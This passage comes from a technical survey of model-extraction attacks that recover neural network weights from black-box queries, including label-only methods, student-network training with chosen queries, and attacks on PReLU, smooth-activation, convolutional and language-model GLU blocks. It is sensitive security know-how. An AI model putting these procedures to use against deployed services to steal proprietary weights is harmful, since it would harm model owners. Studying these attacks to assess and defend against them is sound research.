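Using exact copies of the earlier layers, Liu and colleagues recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every layer of Model III after the third. Foerster and colleagues had been stuck at the fourth layer of a network with this architecture. But a real attack has to recover each layer using imperfect results from the layers before it, so Liu and colleagues also worked on precision.

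The unknown scale of each recovered neuron caused some of the error. In the second layer of one MNIST network, the scaling factors ranged from 0.56 to 161.71, and such differences magnify rounding errors when the attacker solves for the next layer. Rescaling the equations made the partial signatures in Model II's third layer about ten times as precise. The share of critical points that could be merged rose from 88.9% to 96.2%. The researchers also avoided points where the slope barely changes, since these are hard to locate exactly. To refine the weights, they reused the many critical points they had already collected instead of slowly walking along each surface.

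The complete attack finished on two of the three networks.

| Model | Effective weights recovered | Coverage | Time | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 99.90% | 73.47% | about 19.5 hours | about 930 million |
| II | 99.68% | 74.82% | about 1.8 hours | about 300 million |
| III | stopped at layer 7 | – | – | – |

On about three quarters of the domain, the copy's output was within 0.04% of the true output for Model I and within 0.003% for Model II. The overall shares of recovered weights overstate the attack's success, because 98% of Model I's weights and 93% of Model II's are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In layers 5 to 7 of Model II, the attack found only 85% to 88% of the effective weights.

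Single weights caused some of the largest losses of coverage. In Model I, coverage of layer 4 fell to 75% because of one missing weight between two neurons that are both active on 23% of the domain. In Model II, an unreachable weight in layer 7 affected 11% of the domain.

In Model III, errors had built up so much by layer 7 that the attack recovered only 12 of 16 signatures, and those imprecisely. It could not determine the signs, so it never reached layer 8. Liu and colleagues say rounding errors are the main remaining limit on complete attacks.

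All these figures are for the box of inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. Liu and colleagues made the box this large so that few neurons would stay on one side of their threshold throughout it. Digit images lie near its centre, where coverage could be much higher or lower than across the whole box.

### Reading the weight from the next layer

An attacker can recover some unreachable weights by examining the next layer. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) do this in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* with cross-layer extraction, which they first devised for neurons that are always active.

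In the square, suppose that the layer after t contains a neuron z with the pre-activation 2t + s − 8, where s is another neuron in t's layer that passes on y when y is positive. The attacker knows t's weight from x but not its weight from b, which we can call w. Wherever t is active, z's pre-activation is

2·(x + w·b) + s − 8 = 2x + 2w·b + s − 8.

The attacker can therefore treat z as if it received x, b and s directly, and solve for their coefficients at z's critical points. The points (0.5, 7), (1, 6) and (2.25, 2) are enough to show that the coefficients are in the ratio 2 : 6 : 1. Dividing the second by the first gives w = 3.

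As with always-active neurons, the points must be diverse, which here means lying on both sides of b's line. The attacker also needs a next-layer neuron like z that switches somewhere b and t are both active. Without one, this method can't recover the weight either.

Ito and colleagues use a directed search to recover query-intensive weights. Their attacker sees only labels, so the search has to find dual points. They start from a known dual point of the receiving neuron and move along the crease where that neuron's surface meets the class boundary, towards the surface of the earlier neuron whose weight is missing. They then step just past that surface, where the earlier neuron is active, and look for a new dual point. If this fails, they start again from another point, up to 16 times.

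### A complete attack using only labels

This work also removed the main obstacle to a complete attack in the label-only setting. The 2025 method finds signs by walking along the class boundary, which takes many queries and is sensitive to small errors in the boundary's direction. Ito and colleagues instead reuse the two boundary directions already measured at each dual point. On a neuron's active side, its weights contribute to the boundary's direction, so the angle between that direction and the neuron's signature tends to vary more across dual points than on the inactive side. After correcting for the distortion that earlier layers introduce, the attacker takes the side with more variation as the active one.

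The comparison used an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, exact data and 50 dual points per neuron. The new method found 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5, and the walk found 337. A further check corrected the new method's last four, using the fact that on a neuron's inactive side, the boundary's direction must be a combination of the weights of the layer's other active neurons.

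False signatures are harder to remove when the attacker sees only labels. Some come from groups of dual points that belong to deeper layers. The attacker can also mistake a piece of the class boundary for a neuron's surface, because many dual points may lie on the same flat piece when seen from the target layer. Ito and colleagues reject a candidate if it is nearly parallel to the measured class boundary at almost every point. To detect deeper neurons, they calculate where the candidate's surface should meet the class boundary elsewhere and check whether the boundary bends there.

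The full attack was tested on four networks with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. It recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | about 5 billion | 98.477% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | about 5 billion | 100.000% |
| MNIST | 6 | about 106 billion | 99.948% |
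| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | about 106 billion | 99.744% |

Agreement here means matching labels on 100,000 random inputs from a normal distribution, most of them far closer to the centre than those in Liu and colleagues' box. Agreement therefore can't be compared with coverage. The attack used almost all its queries to collect dual points. It took nearly 400,000 queries per parameter on the networks with four hidden layers, which have only 13,546 parameters.

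Shortly before, Carlini and colleagues had added a complete label-only attack to their 2025 paper, but they ran it on a network they had built for the purpose. According to Ito and colleagues, the network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons with mutually perpendicular weights, and its biases make each neuron active on about half of the sampled inputs. Finding inputs that activate each neuron and inputs that leave it inactive is much easier in such a network than in a trained one.

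### Working with less precise outputs

*Navigating the Deep* and the label-only attack both assume high-precision arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that such cryptanalytic attacks typically need 64-bit numbers and have targeted only fairly small or simple networks, so they don't apply to the larger 16-bit networks it studies.

Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, get more precision from the same queries when a network returns several raw outputs. At a neuron's critical point, the slope of every output that depends on that neuron jumps by a multiple of the same signature. A network with ten outputs can therefore give ten noisy measurements of one signature. Combining them into a single estimate recovered weights more accurately than using one output, especially with 32-bit arithmetic. They also measured slopes over longer steps, which reduces rounding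 error as long as each step stays within one linear region. At lower precision, their test sometimes failed to detect that a step had crossed into another region, which could make the estimates worse.

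## Choosing queries for training a copy of the network, 2020 to 2026

An attacker can also recover weights by sending the target many inputs, training a student network on the answers, and reading the weights from the student. This method, in which the target is called the teacher, doesn't require finding critical points. Training changes the student's weights in small steps to reduce its loss, usually the average squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Tramèr and colleagues trained copies this way in 2016, but only to reproduce the target's behaviour. Recovering the weights requires queries whose answers only the teacher's weights, or equivalent versions of them, can fit.

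### Why matching every answer is not enough

Suppose a teacher with a single input x has two neurons and outputs max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2). The attacker queries it at 0, 3 and 5, and gets 0, 3 and 7. A student whose two neurons both switch on at 1.5 outputs 2·max(0, x − 1.5), which also gives 0, 3 and 7. Its loss is zero, so training stops, although neither neuron switches on at the right input. The two networks differ only between 1 and 2, where the attacker sent no queries.

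These three queries include inputs on both sides of each teacher neuron's switching point, so they form a fully diverse set. That is enough to find signs when the attacker already knows where each neuron switches. A student also has to learn the switching points, and distant queries on either side don't narrow down their locations enough.

The same thing happens in larger networks. Biswas and colleagues trained a student on labels from their 256-neuron ReLU network. The student matched the network on every test input, but on only 33% of inputs spread more widely.

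### Queries close to every hyperplane

In the example, queries at 0.9, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.1 would rule out the wrong student, because the teacher outputs 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.2 there, while the student outputs 0, 0, 0.8 and 1.2. Tian (2019), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, proved that queries like these are enough for networks with one hidden layer, under some further conditions. The attacker needs enough queries near each teacher neuron's hyperplane, and shifts them by small steps to get points on both sides. If training then brings the loss gradient close to zero at every query, each teacher neuron has a student neuron with nearly the same weights and bias, up to scale.

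The proof relies on the fact that kinks in different places can't cancel each other. If the student matches the teacher all around a hyperplane where the teacher has a kink, the student must have a kink there too. Some student neuron must also be active on enough of the queries near that hyperplane, because inactive neurons receive no training signal. Wider students are more likely to meet this condition.

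Tian describes two ways to add the small steps:

- Move each query that is near a neuron's hyperplane forwards and backwards along that neuron's weights. This is efficient, but the attacker would have to know the weights already.
- Move every query forwards and backwards along every input axis. This requires no knowledge of the teacher, but with 784 pixels it adds 1,568 queries per image, or about 94 million for the 60,000 MNIST training images.

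The number of starting queries also grows linearly with the number of inputs in the first case and quadratically in the second. Even then, the attacker can't check that enough queries lie near each hyperplane, since they are still trying to find the hyperplanes. For deeper networks, Tian's guarantee covers only the first layer, and the number of queries grows exponentially with depth.

### Expand-and-Cluster

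Good queries don't help if training gets stuck. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) built a teacher with four inputs and four hidden neurons and trained 20 students of the same width on it, but none reached zero loss. Students with more neurons did much better, because a wider network has many more weight settings that reproduce the teacher exactly. The attacker then has to find the teacher's neurons among the extra ones.

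A student with zero loss must contain every teacher neuron at least once, and its other neurons must have no overall effect. For instance, a teacher neuron with an outgoing weight of 3 may appear as two copies with outgoing weights of 1 and 2. Two further neurons may have the same incoming weights as each other and outgoing weights of 5 and −5, so that they cancel. The incoming weights of such a pair are arbitrary and differ from student to student, whereas the teacher's neurons turn up in all of them. The method uses this difference:

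1. **Expand.** Quickly train students of increasing width until one gets close to zero loss. Four times the teacher's width is often enough.
2. **Train.** Train several students of that width from different random starting weights, and reduce the loss as far as possible.
3. **Cluster.** Collect the incoming weights of all the students' first-layer neurons and group those that nearly match. Keep a group only if it is large enough compared with the number of students and its members point in nearly the same direction.
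4. **Collapse.** Replace each group with a single neuron, taken from the student with the lowest loss. In a deeper network, pass the queries through the recovered layer and repeat the procedure with students that have one layer fewer.
5. **Fine-tune.** Train the whole reconstructed network on the same queries.

The number of groups gives the width of the layer, so the attacker doesn't have to know it in advance. For ReLU and several other activation functions, the students may contain a neuron with the wrong sign and correct for it with a linear term. The attacker then recovers the weights only up to sign and fits a linear term to correct the outputs.

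Martinelli and colleagues recovered 118 of 150 deliberately difficult teachers using students four times as wide as the teacher. Teachers with many neurons and few inputs were the hardest to recover. The method also recovered a trained MNIST network with 256 hidden neurons, but with two extra neurons. It recovered another with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, with four extra in the last layer. For a ReLU network with 64 neurons trained on CIFAR10, it returned almost twice as many neurons.

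These experiments mostly used the teacher's own training images as queries. For a teacher trained on digits, clothing images from Fashion-MNIST worked about as well. Martinelli and colleagues left open which queries are informative and how many an attacker needs.

### Adding noise that pushes in one direction

In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) studied this question using a larger MNIST teacher with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. They measured success by cosine distance, which is 0 if the recovered and true weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

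| Queries | Number | Average cosine distance | Worst neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST training images | 60,000 | 0.715 | 0.903 |
| with rotated copies | 180,000 | 0.0175 | 0.870 |
| with flipped copies | 180,000 | 0.0196 | 0.874 |
| with noise between −1 and 1 | 180,000 | 0.504 | 0.892 |
| with biased noise up to 1 | 180,000 | 0.0000000253 | 0.000000334 |
| with biased noise up to 0.5 | 180,000 | 0.358 | 0.877 |
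| with biased noise up to 2 | 180,000 | 0.0151 | 0.870 |

When the queries were the training images alone, the students' loss was only about 0.0001, but most of the recovered weights were wrong. Their loss on Fashion-MNIST images was about 5. An attacker can also measure the loss on a different set of images, since this takes only a few more queries. Beiser and colleagues attribute the failure to using only 60,000 queries for a teacher with about 407,000 parameters.

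More queries were not enough by themselves. The versions with rotations, flips and ordinary noise each had three times as many, and Beiser and colleagues count all three as failures, though the average error with rotations and flips was much lower than with plain images. With rotations, about ten neurons as far off as the worst one would account for the whole average error, so most of the other 502 were probably right. Ordinary noise left far more neurons wrong.

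Biased noise means adding two noisy copies of each image. In one copy, every pixel gets a random amount between 0 and 1, and in the other, every pixel gets a random amount between −1 and 0. To see why this differs from noise between −1 and 1, write w₁ to w₇₈₄ for a neuron's weights and n₁ to n₇₈₄ for the noise on each pixel. The neuron's pre-activation changes by

w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₇₈₄n₇₈₄.

Let S be the sum of the weights and Q the sum of their squares. Noise between −1 and 1 averages zero and has a variance of 1/3 per pixel, so the change in the pre-activation also averages zero and has a variance of Q/3. Positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, so it shifts the pre-activation by S/2 on average, and the negative copy shifts it by −S/2. Across the two copies, the variance is

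Q/12 + S²/4.

This is larger than Q/3 whenever S² is larger than Q. Suppose the weights average 0.01 and have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then S is 7.84 and Q is about 7.92. Ordinary noise changes the pre-activation by about 1.6 (one standard deviation) and biased noise by about 4.0, although no pixel changes by more than 1 in either case. A slight tendency of the weights towards one sign is enough to make S² larger than Q, because S grows with the number of pixels and √Q grows only with the square root of that number.

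Larger changes are more likely to move a query across the neuron's hyperplane, which is also the purpose of Tian's small steps. Beiser and colleagues measured the pre-activations and found that they varied much more with biased noise than with ordinary noise. But the greater variance can't be the full explanation, because the bias doesn't help a neuron whose weights sum to nearly zero. Some of the 512 neurons probably come close to this, yet even the worst one was recovered almost exactly.

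The amount of noise also matters. Beiser and colleagues chose a maximum of 1 because the pixel values have a standard deviation of 1, and both half and double that amount failed. According to them, too much noise fails because it pushes queries far from the bend in the activation function, where the function is almost straight and reveals little.

### Starting from 5,000 images

They then trained teachers of different sizes on only 5,000 MNIST images and built all the queries from those images. Without extra queries, they could recover teachers with up to 32 hidden neurons. Biased noise raised the limit to 256, but they still could not recover the teacher with 512, perhaps because many noisy versions of the same few images add little information.

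Beiser and colleagues made more varied images by cutting up the digits and stitching nine patches together in a 3 × 3 grid, which they call grid composition. One can make about 5,000⁹ such images from 5,000 originals. The researchers made 60,000 and added positive and negative noise copies, which was enough to recover the 512-neuron teacher. That teacher has about 81 parameters for each of the 5,000 originals, a ratio the paper gives as up to 100. The grid images did not work without the noise. For the teacher trained on all 60,000 original images, the grid images recovered most neurons but left the worst one at a cosine distance of 0.577. Biased noise on ordinary images gave the best result for that teacher, so grid composition helps mainly when images are scarce.

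All these teachers have one hidden layer and use a smooth activation function chosen because it has no symmetries. A teacher with 1,024 neurons exceeded the memory of the researchers' computers. In a deeper network, noise that varies the first layer's pre-activations may not vary those of later layers, and the experiments don't test this.

### Choosing queries on which students disagree

In the small example at the start of this section, one student's neurons both switch at 1.5. Suppose another student's neurons switch at 1 and 2. The two students give the same outputs at 0, 3 and 5, and differ most at 1.5, so the teacher's output at 1.5 must differ from at least one of theirs. The attacker can find this query by comparing the students, without knowing where the teacher's neurons switch.

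Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, used this idea to choose all their queries. They trained a committee of students with the same architecture as the teacher. They then adjusted random inputs by gradient descent to increase the average difference between the students' outputs. This required no queries to the teacher, because the attacker owns the students. They sent the adjusted inputs to the teacher, added its answers to the training data, trained the students further and repeated the process.

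The first version of their disagreement measure favoured inputs that made all the outputs large, so they divide each student's outputs by the sum of those outputs' absolute values before comparing them. The resulting queries look like random noise, but random noise doesn't work nearly as well. They compared several kinds of queries on a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs.

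| Queries | Number | Average error, hidden layer | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training images | 60,000 | 0.035 | 1.06 |
| Several image sets | 260,000 | 0.021 | 1.35 |
| Random, normally distributed | 550,000 | 0.004 | 3.4 |
| Chosen by the committee | 550,000 | 0.0000035 | 0.000044 |

With random queries, most recovered weights were close to the true ones, but some were far off. Beiser and colleagues' rotated images gave similar results.

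The largest network that Goldfeder and colleagues recovered has 3,072 inputs, 512 hidden neurons, 100 outputs and about 1.6 million parameters. Recovering it took 5.5 million queries, and no parameter was off by more than 0.000092. They also used 3.3 million queries to recover a network with five hidden layers (128, 80, 40, 32 and 16 neurons) to within 0.0001.

They make stronger assumptions about the teacher than the other researchers in this section. The attacker knows the architecture, and the teacher's owner

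- set the starting weights at random with a standard formula for their spread;
- scaled the training data to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5;
- trained the network by some form of gradient descent.

The attacker doesn't need the training data, the exact training method or the length of training. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that weights often move little during training, so students whose starting weights come from the same distribution as the teacher's have a good chance of reaching its final weights. Their tests support this only in part. Teachers trained for 5,000 passes through the data took three times as many queries as those trained for 25, but untrained teachers were also harder to recover, because their outputs hardly vary. The method failed when every student started close to the teacher's actual starting weights, because the students in the committee disagreed too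 little.

Goldfeder and colleagues present their own results as refuting Martinelli and colleagues' conclusion that students as narrow as the teacher usually get stuck. But Martinelli and colleagues built their teachers to be difficult, with up to four neurons per input, while the teachers in *Sequencing the Neurome* were ordinary trained classifiers with at least six inputs per first-layer neuron. The committee method also fails sometimes. It succeeded in at least two thirds of runs on the networks reported, and it worked less well on narrow, deep networks and with standard ReLU, so the main experiments use Leaky ReLU.

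### Students whose neurons leave the data

*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed Expand-and-Cluster, examines why students get stuck. It defines a student neuron as in-bounds if at least one query lies on each side of its hyperplane. During training, the hyperplane can drift past the edge of the queries. If the neuron is then inactive on all of them, small changes to its weights don't change the loss, so training can't bring it back. If it is active on all of them, it contributes only a linear function. The queries therefore need to be diverse enough to lie on both sides of the student neurons' hyperplanes as well as the teacher's.

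Sandbrink and colleagues trained students on teachers with 2 to 16 neurons. Students succeeded more often when the teacher's weight vectors pointed in very different directions than when they were nearly parallel. They also succeeded more often with more inputs and fewer teacher neurons, which fits the different results of Martinelli and Goldfeder. An attacker can't choose the teacher's weights but can change how the student trains. Raising the learning rate of the outgoing weights and lowering that of the hidden neurons' biases kept more neurons in-bounds and increased the success rate. Some students still failed with every neuron in-bounds, for example when two student neurons converged to the same teacher neuron and left another unmatched.

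### How training compares with geometric methods

On networks they can handle, geometric attacks are more precise than training a copy. Goldfeder and colleagues list a largest error of 0.0000000014 for the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues on a network with 128 hidden neurons, and 0.000054 for their own. Part of the gap arises because they used 32-bit numbers and Carlini and colleagues used 64-bit. Goldfeder and colleagues made 825,000 queries instead of 2.9 million, but collected more data in total because their teacher returned ten numbers per query and the earlier one returned a single number. The cosine distance of 0.0000000253 achieved with biased noise corresponds to an angle of about 0.013 degrees, or a relative error of roughly one part in 4,400, so it is less precise than it looks.

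The geometric methods work only with piecewise linear activation functions. Expand-and-Cluster worked on MNIST teacher networks with seven activation functions, including smooth ones such as tanh. The committee method also recovered tanh networks with up to four hidden layers.

Geometric attacks choose most queries based on earlier answers and place many of them extremely close together. For Expand-and-Cluster, the attacker can prepare every query in advance, and ordinary images with some noise may be enough. The committee method needs several rounds of queries, but the attacker can send each round as one large batch. All of these student methods use the teacher's numerical outputs and would need changes to work with labels alone.

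**Guarantees.** Neither Expand-and-Cluster nor the committee method has been proven to succeed. Tian's theorem applies if training reaches a small enough gradient, but does not prove that it will. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) has a stronger result for a narrower class of networks. It proves that the weights of certain networks with polynomial activation functions can be recovered layer by layer. Its algorithm estimates slopes from chosen queries, which must be diverse enough for the slopes to span all the directions of the layer's weights. A further step then separates the individual neurons.

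An attacker can usually tell whether training has worked, even without a proof. In experiments by Goldfeder and colleagues, all the successful runs and none of the failed ones ended with both a loss near zero and several student networks that had the same weights.

Training might also recover some weights that geometric attacks miss. Liu and colleagues' unreachable weights don't show at any critical point of the receiving neuron, but they do affect the output elsewhere, and a student has to match the output at every input the attacker queries. It is uncertain whether this helps in practice, because Liu and colleagues found these weights in deep, narrow networks. Goldfeder and colleagues found such networks much harder to recover than deep, wide ones, and in a few cases could not recover them at all.

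## Other activation functions and architectures, 2024 to 2026

The geometric attacks need ReLU's bend at zero. Its flat side, where negative values become zero, makes signs easier to find because the output stops responding to an inactive neuron, but it also hides that neuron's outgoing weights. Some networks use functions that bend but have no flat side, and many language models use smooth functions with no sharp bend.

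### Functions that bend but block nothing

PReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a slope s that the network learns for each neuron, while Leaky ReLU uses a fixed slope. The output's gradient still jumps where a neuron's pre-activation crosses zero, and the jump is 1 − s times as large as with ReLU, so it reveals the neuron's signature unless s = 1.

Suppose every hidden neuron in the example network has a slope of 0.1. The plateau disappears, because u and v now pass on a tenth of their pre-activations when they are inactive, and neuron 1's line becomes visible along its whole length. At a critical point of u near (4.15, 0), neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. Neuron 3 still passes on 0.05x + 0.2y − 0.5, so all three weights contribute to u's slope:

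a1·(1, 1) + a2·(1, −1) + a3·(0.05, 0.2) = (−2.05, 5.8).

With two inputs, the attacker has too few equations to find even one of the weights. A third input would normally add a third equation, and the attacker could then solve for all three weights at this one point. A ReLU network would give only a partial signature there.

*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* works out how this shortage of directions, which also affects ReLU networks, limits the width of a layer. With ReLU, about half of a layer's neurons are inactive and drop out of the equations, so a layer can be up to about twice as wide as the narrowest layer before it. With PReLU, none drop out, so a layer can't be wider than the narrowest layer before it. To confirm the ReLU limit, the researchers ran the 2020 program on a 10-30-30-1 network, and the program failed.

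As with ReLU, a second critical point of u from another region, such as (−8, 7.5), can supply the missing equations, and further points can then confirm that the first two belong to the same neuron.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, present a signature method for PReLU networks with widening layers. The method needs only labels, and they report testing it on several hundred such networks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, combine several points to recover widening networks from numerical outputs.

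The assisted attack by Biswas and colleagues recovered most of a deep layer with Leaky ReLU and none of it with ReLU, so letting negative values through can make a large difference. But it doesn't reveal every weight. In the earlier square with vertical strips, t would now receive two values at its surface, x and b's output s·(x − 2). Both change only with x, so the attacker would learn one combination of the two weights from the jump but couldn't separate them.

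### Signs when both sides respond

The test that moves one neuron at a time fails with PReLU because the output responds on both sides of the neuron's surface. The neuron wiggle can still detect a signal, but the inactive side now produces the same signal multiplied by s, the neuron's slope for negative inputs. In a 196-50-50-1 network, the wiggle gave the wrong sign for 2 of 50 neurons in the first layer and 15 of 50 in the second. In a 784-210-210-1 network with every slope above 0.9, the errors were 29 of 210 in the first layer and 48 of 210 in the second.

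The PReLU paper instead recovers signs and slopes together with the next layer's weights. It treats each neuron as a pair, one passing on only positive pre-activations and the other only negative ones. In the example network with slopes of 0.1, neuron 2 then has two weights to u, −4 through its positive half and −0.4 through its negative half. A critical point of u can reveal only one of them, depending on the sign of neuron 2's pre-activation there. The attacker therefore again needs a fully diverse set, with critical points on both sides of every neuron in the layer. If all slopes lie between 0 and 1, the half whose weight is larger in magnitude is the positive one, and dividing the smaller weight by the larger gives the slope.

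About half of the entries are new at first, and fewer remain with each further point, so the number of points grows only with the logarithm of the layer's width. The method found every sign in all eight networks where the researchers compared it with the wiggle. It also lets the attacker refine the slopes along with the next layer's weights. For a 32-16-16-1 network, the copy's worst-case error was about 0.000001, compared with 0.55 when the researchers measured each slope separately. The complete attacks were on small networks, though, and the largest with two hidden layers had 4,421 parameters. With 784 inputs, the refinement step failed for some neurons, which also happened with ReLU.

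The same paper shows that an attacker can work from probabilities instead of raw outputs. The logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities equals the difference between those classes' raw outputs, and this difference bends at the same places as the outputs. If the service returns only the few most likely classes, the results at the two ends of a search line may have fewer than two classes in common. The attacker then moves the ends closer together until they share at least two classes.

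The rule for finding signs fails if slopes can exceed 1, but the attacker no longer needs it. Write P with subscript s for PReLU with slope s. For every positive s,

Pₛ(t) = −s · P₁/ₛ(−t).

A neuron with slope 0.1 computes the same function as one with negated incoming weights, a slope of 10, and outgoing weights multiplied by −0.1. Either sign of the incoming weights is correct as long as the slope and outgoing weights match it. Ma and colleagues use this symmetry, which they call flip-and-scaling, to remove the restriction to slopes below 1.

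*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends the attacks to Leaky ReLU, HardTanh, ELU and the step function, using either raw outputs or labels. Each function reveals different information about the weights. HardTanh is flat below −1 and above 1, so each neuron has two parallel critical surfaces, and the distance between them gives the size of its weights, which an attacker can't recover with ReLU. A step function is flat on both sides of zero and jumps in value there, so an attacker can find the critical surface but gets no slope from it.

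### Smooth functions

SiLU and GELU look like ReLU with a rounded corner. SiLU, for example, is t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is about 9.9995 at t = 10 and −0.0005 at t = −10. Both functions curve in a band around zero and are nearly straight on either side, so a neuron has no exact point at which it switches.

Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, attack networks whose activation functions, such as SiLU, GELU, SELU and the sigmoid, become almost linear outside a narrow band. Their method compares neighbouring, nearly linear zones and uses higher derivatives, which measure how the slope changes.

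Suppose the example network uses SiLU, and an input lies in neuron 3's band but far outside the other neurons' bands. Nearly all of the output's curvature then comes from neuron 3. Because its weights are (0.5, 2), the second derivatives are proportional to 0.5² = 0.25 in x, 2² = 4 in y, and 0.5·2 = 1 for x and y together. Their ratios give neuron 3's signature, (1, 4). The attacker still needs an input near the neuron's surface, as with ReLU, but does not have to hit the surface exactly.

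Asselineau and colleagues found that signatures are easier to recover for several of these functions than for ReLU, and that an attacker can also identify the activation function. But Zhang and colleagues report that the attack requires high numerical precision and may recover only some of the parameters.

Zhang and colleagues found a different leak in systems that compute on private data. These systems often store numbers as integers of limited size, which wrap around from the largest value to the smallest. The wraparound makes the output jump even if the activation function is smooth. The researchers used these jumps to recover all the parameters of such networks at much lower precision than earlier work needed. The attack doesn't work on networks that use ordinary floating-point numbers, which don't wrap around.

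In a wide layer, many neurons may be in their bands at once. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, address this for the feed-forward blocks of small image classifiers that use the transformer architecture, as most language models do. The curvature of each output is a different mixture of the same neurons' contributions, so they used 8,193 queries to measure 16 mixtures and searched for one set of weight directions consistent with all of them. The recovered directions had an average cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. A cosine of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, which is far less precise than the attacks on ReLU networks. Still, when they kept these directions and fitted the block's other parameters, the classifier with the replacement block chose the same label as the original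 more than 92% of the time.

### Gated blocks in language models

Many recent language models use gated linear unit (GLU) blocks, in which each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the input, the gate p and the value q. The unit applies an activation function such as SiLU to p and multiplies the result by q. With SiLU, the output is SiLU(p)·q, which is neither piecewise linear nor a smooth function of a single weighted sum.

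*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) recovers these blocks by querying each input x together with −x. Suppose a unit's gate has the weighted sum p = 2 at x, its other weighted sum is q = 3, and its outgoing weight is 1. Both sums change sign at −x, so the unit outputs 5.285 at x and 0.715 at −x. The two outputs add up to 6, which is p·q, and differ by 4.570, which is p·q·tanh(p/2). If the attacker had the gate's weights with the wrong sign, p would be −2, and the predicted sum would be −6, but the predicted difference would still be 4.570. The difference therefore depends on the gate's size but not its sign, which the attacker can get from the sum.

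The attack has four main steps:

1. Estimate the block's curvature at random inputs and search it for the directions of the gates' weights.
2. Use the differences to find the size of each gate's weights, along with the value and output weights. For small p, p·tanh(p/2) is about p²/2, and for large p it is about |p|, so the attacker needs both small and large inputs to separate the gate's size from the other weights.
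3. Use the sums to find all the signs from one system of linear equations.
4. Refine the directions and round the weights to the format in which the model stores them.

"Bias-free" means that neither sum has a constant added, so negating x also negates p. The inputs x and −x therefore lie on opposite sides of every gate, as they did for every neuron in the bias-free networks that Milli and colleagues attacked in 2018. With a bias, this would not hold, and the sums and differences would no longer separate as described above. All the models that Shi and Fu tested are bias-free.

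"Isolated" is a much stronger condition because the attacker chooses the block's input and sees its full output. In a complete language model, earlier layers produce that input from text, and later layers process the output.

| Model | Arithmetic | Inputs covered | Outputs covered | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | 64-bit | all 1,024 | 128 | 0.000004% to 0.0009% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 64-bit | 256 | 128 | 0.20% |
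| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | 64-bit | all 1,152 | all 1,152 | 0.49% |
| T5-v1.1-small, one layer | 32-bit | 192 | all 512 | 0.31% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one layer | 16-bit (bfloat16) | 192 | 512 | 4.6% |

These errors measure the difference between the outputs of the recovered and original blocks on random inputs. The last row uses the format in which Qwen's weights are stored, and only 2.19% of the weights recovered in that format exactly matched the stored ones. The median gate direction was almost perfect, but the worst was nearly perpendicular to its closest match. The rows differ in model and size as well as arithmetic, so they don't show how much of the error comes from rounding. The attacks on Qwen took between 9.9 million and 28.5 million queries.

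### Convolution, pooling and recurrence

In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image, and all the neurons in a channel use the same weights, called a kernel, at different positions. The attacker therefore has far fewer weights to find. But max pooling, which divides a channel's values into small windows and passes on only the largest value in each, makes the switches harder to detect.

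For example, with three inputs, a kernel (2, 5) and a bias of −4, the two neurons compute A = 2x₁ + 5x₂ − 4 and B = 2x₂ + 5x₃ − 4, and the pooling layer keeps the larger one. When A switches on, the output bends only if B is negative, since otherwise the pooling layer passes on B. Pooling also creates a new kind of bend where A and B are equal and positive, because the layer changes from one to the other. The jump in slope there is a multiple of the difference between the two neurons' weights, (2, 3, −5). Since both neurons use the same kernel, shifted by one position, the first entry and the negative of the last give the kernel (2, 5), and the middle entry, 5 − 2 = 3, confirms it.

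The multiple may be negative, so the kernel could also be (−2, −5), and the bias cancels out of the difference. The attacker finds the kernel's sign and the bias from one point where a neuron switches. At (2, 0, 0), A is zero and its switch is visible, so B must be negative. The kernel (2, 5) gives a bias of −4, so B is −4, as required. The attacker rejects (−2, −5) because it gives a bias of 4, so B would be 4 and would hide A's switch.

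Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, combine the two kinds of point in this way. They found that ties between neurons are far more common than visible switches. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026), in *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*, use the same kind of tie and also use the patches. Because each neuron depends on a limited part of the image, the attacker can more easily work out where a critical point comes from and discard unsuitable ones. They recovered accurate weights from a compact network trained on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues' attack on unknown architectures uses the positions of the zeros in the recovered vectors to infer the kernel size, the spacing between patches and the pooling window.

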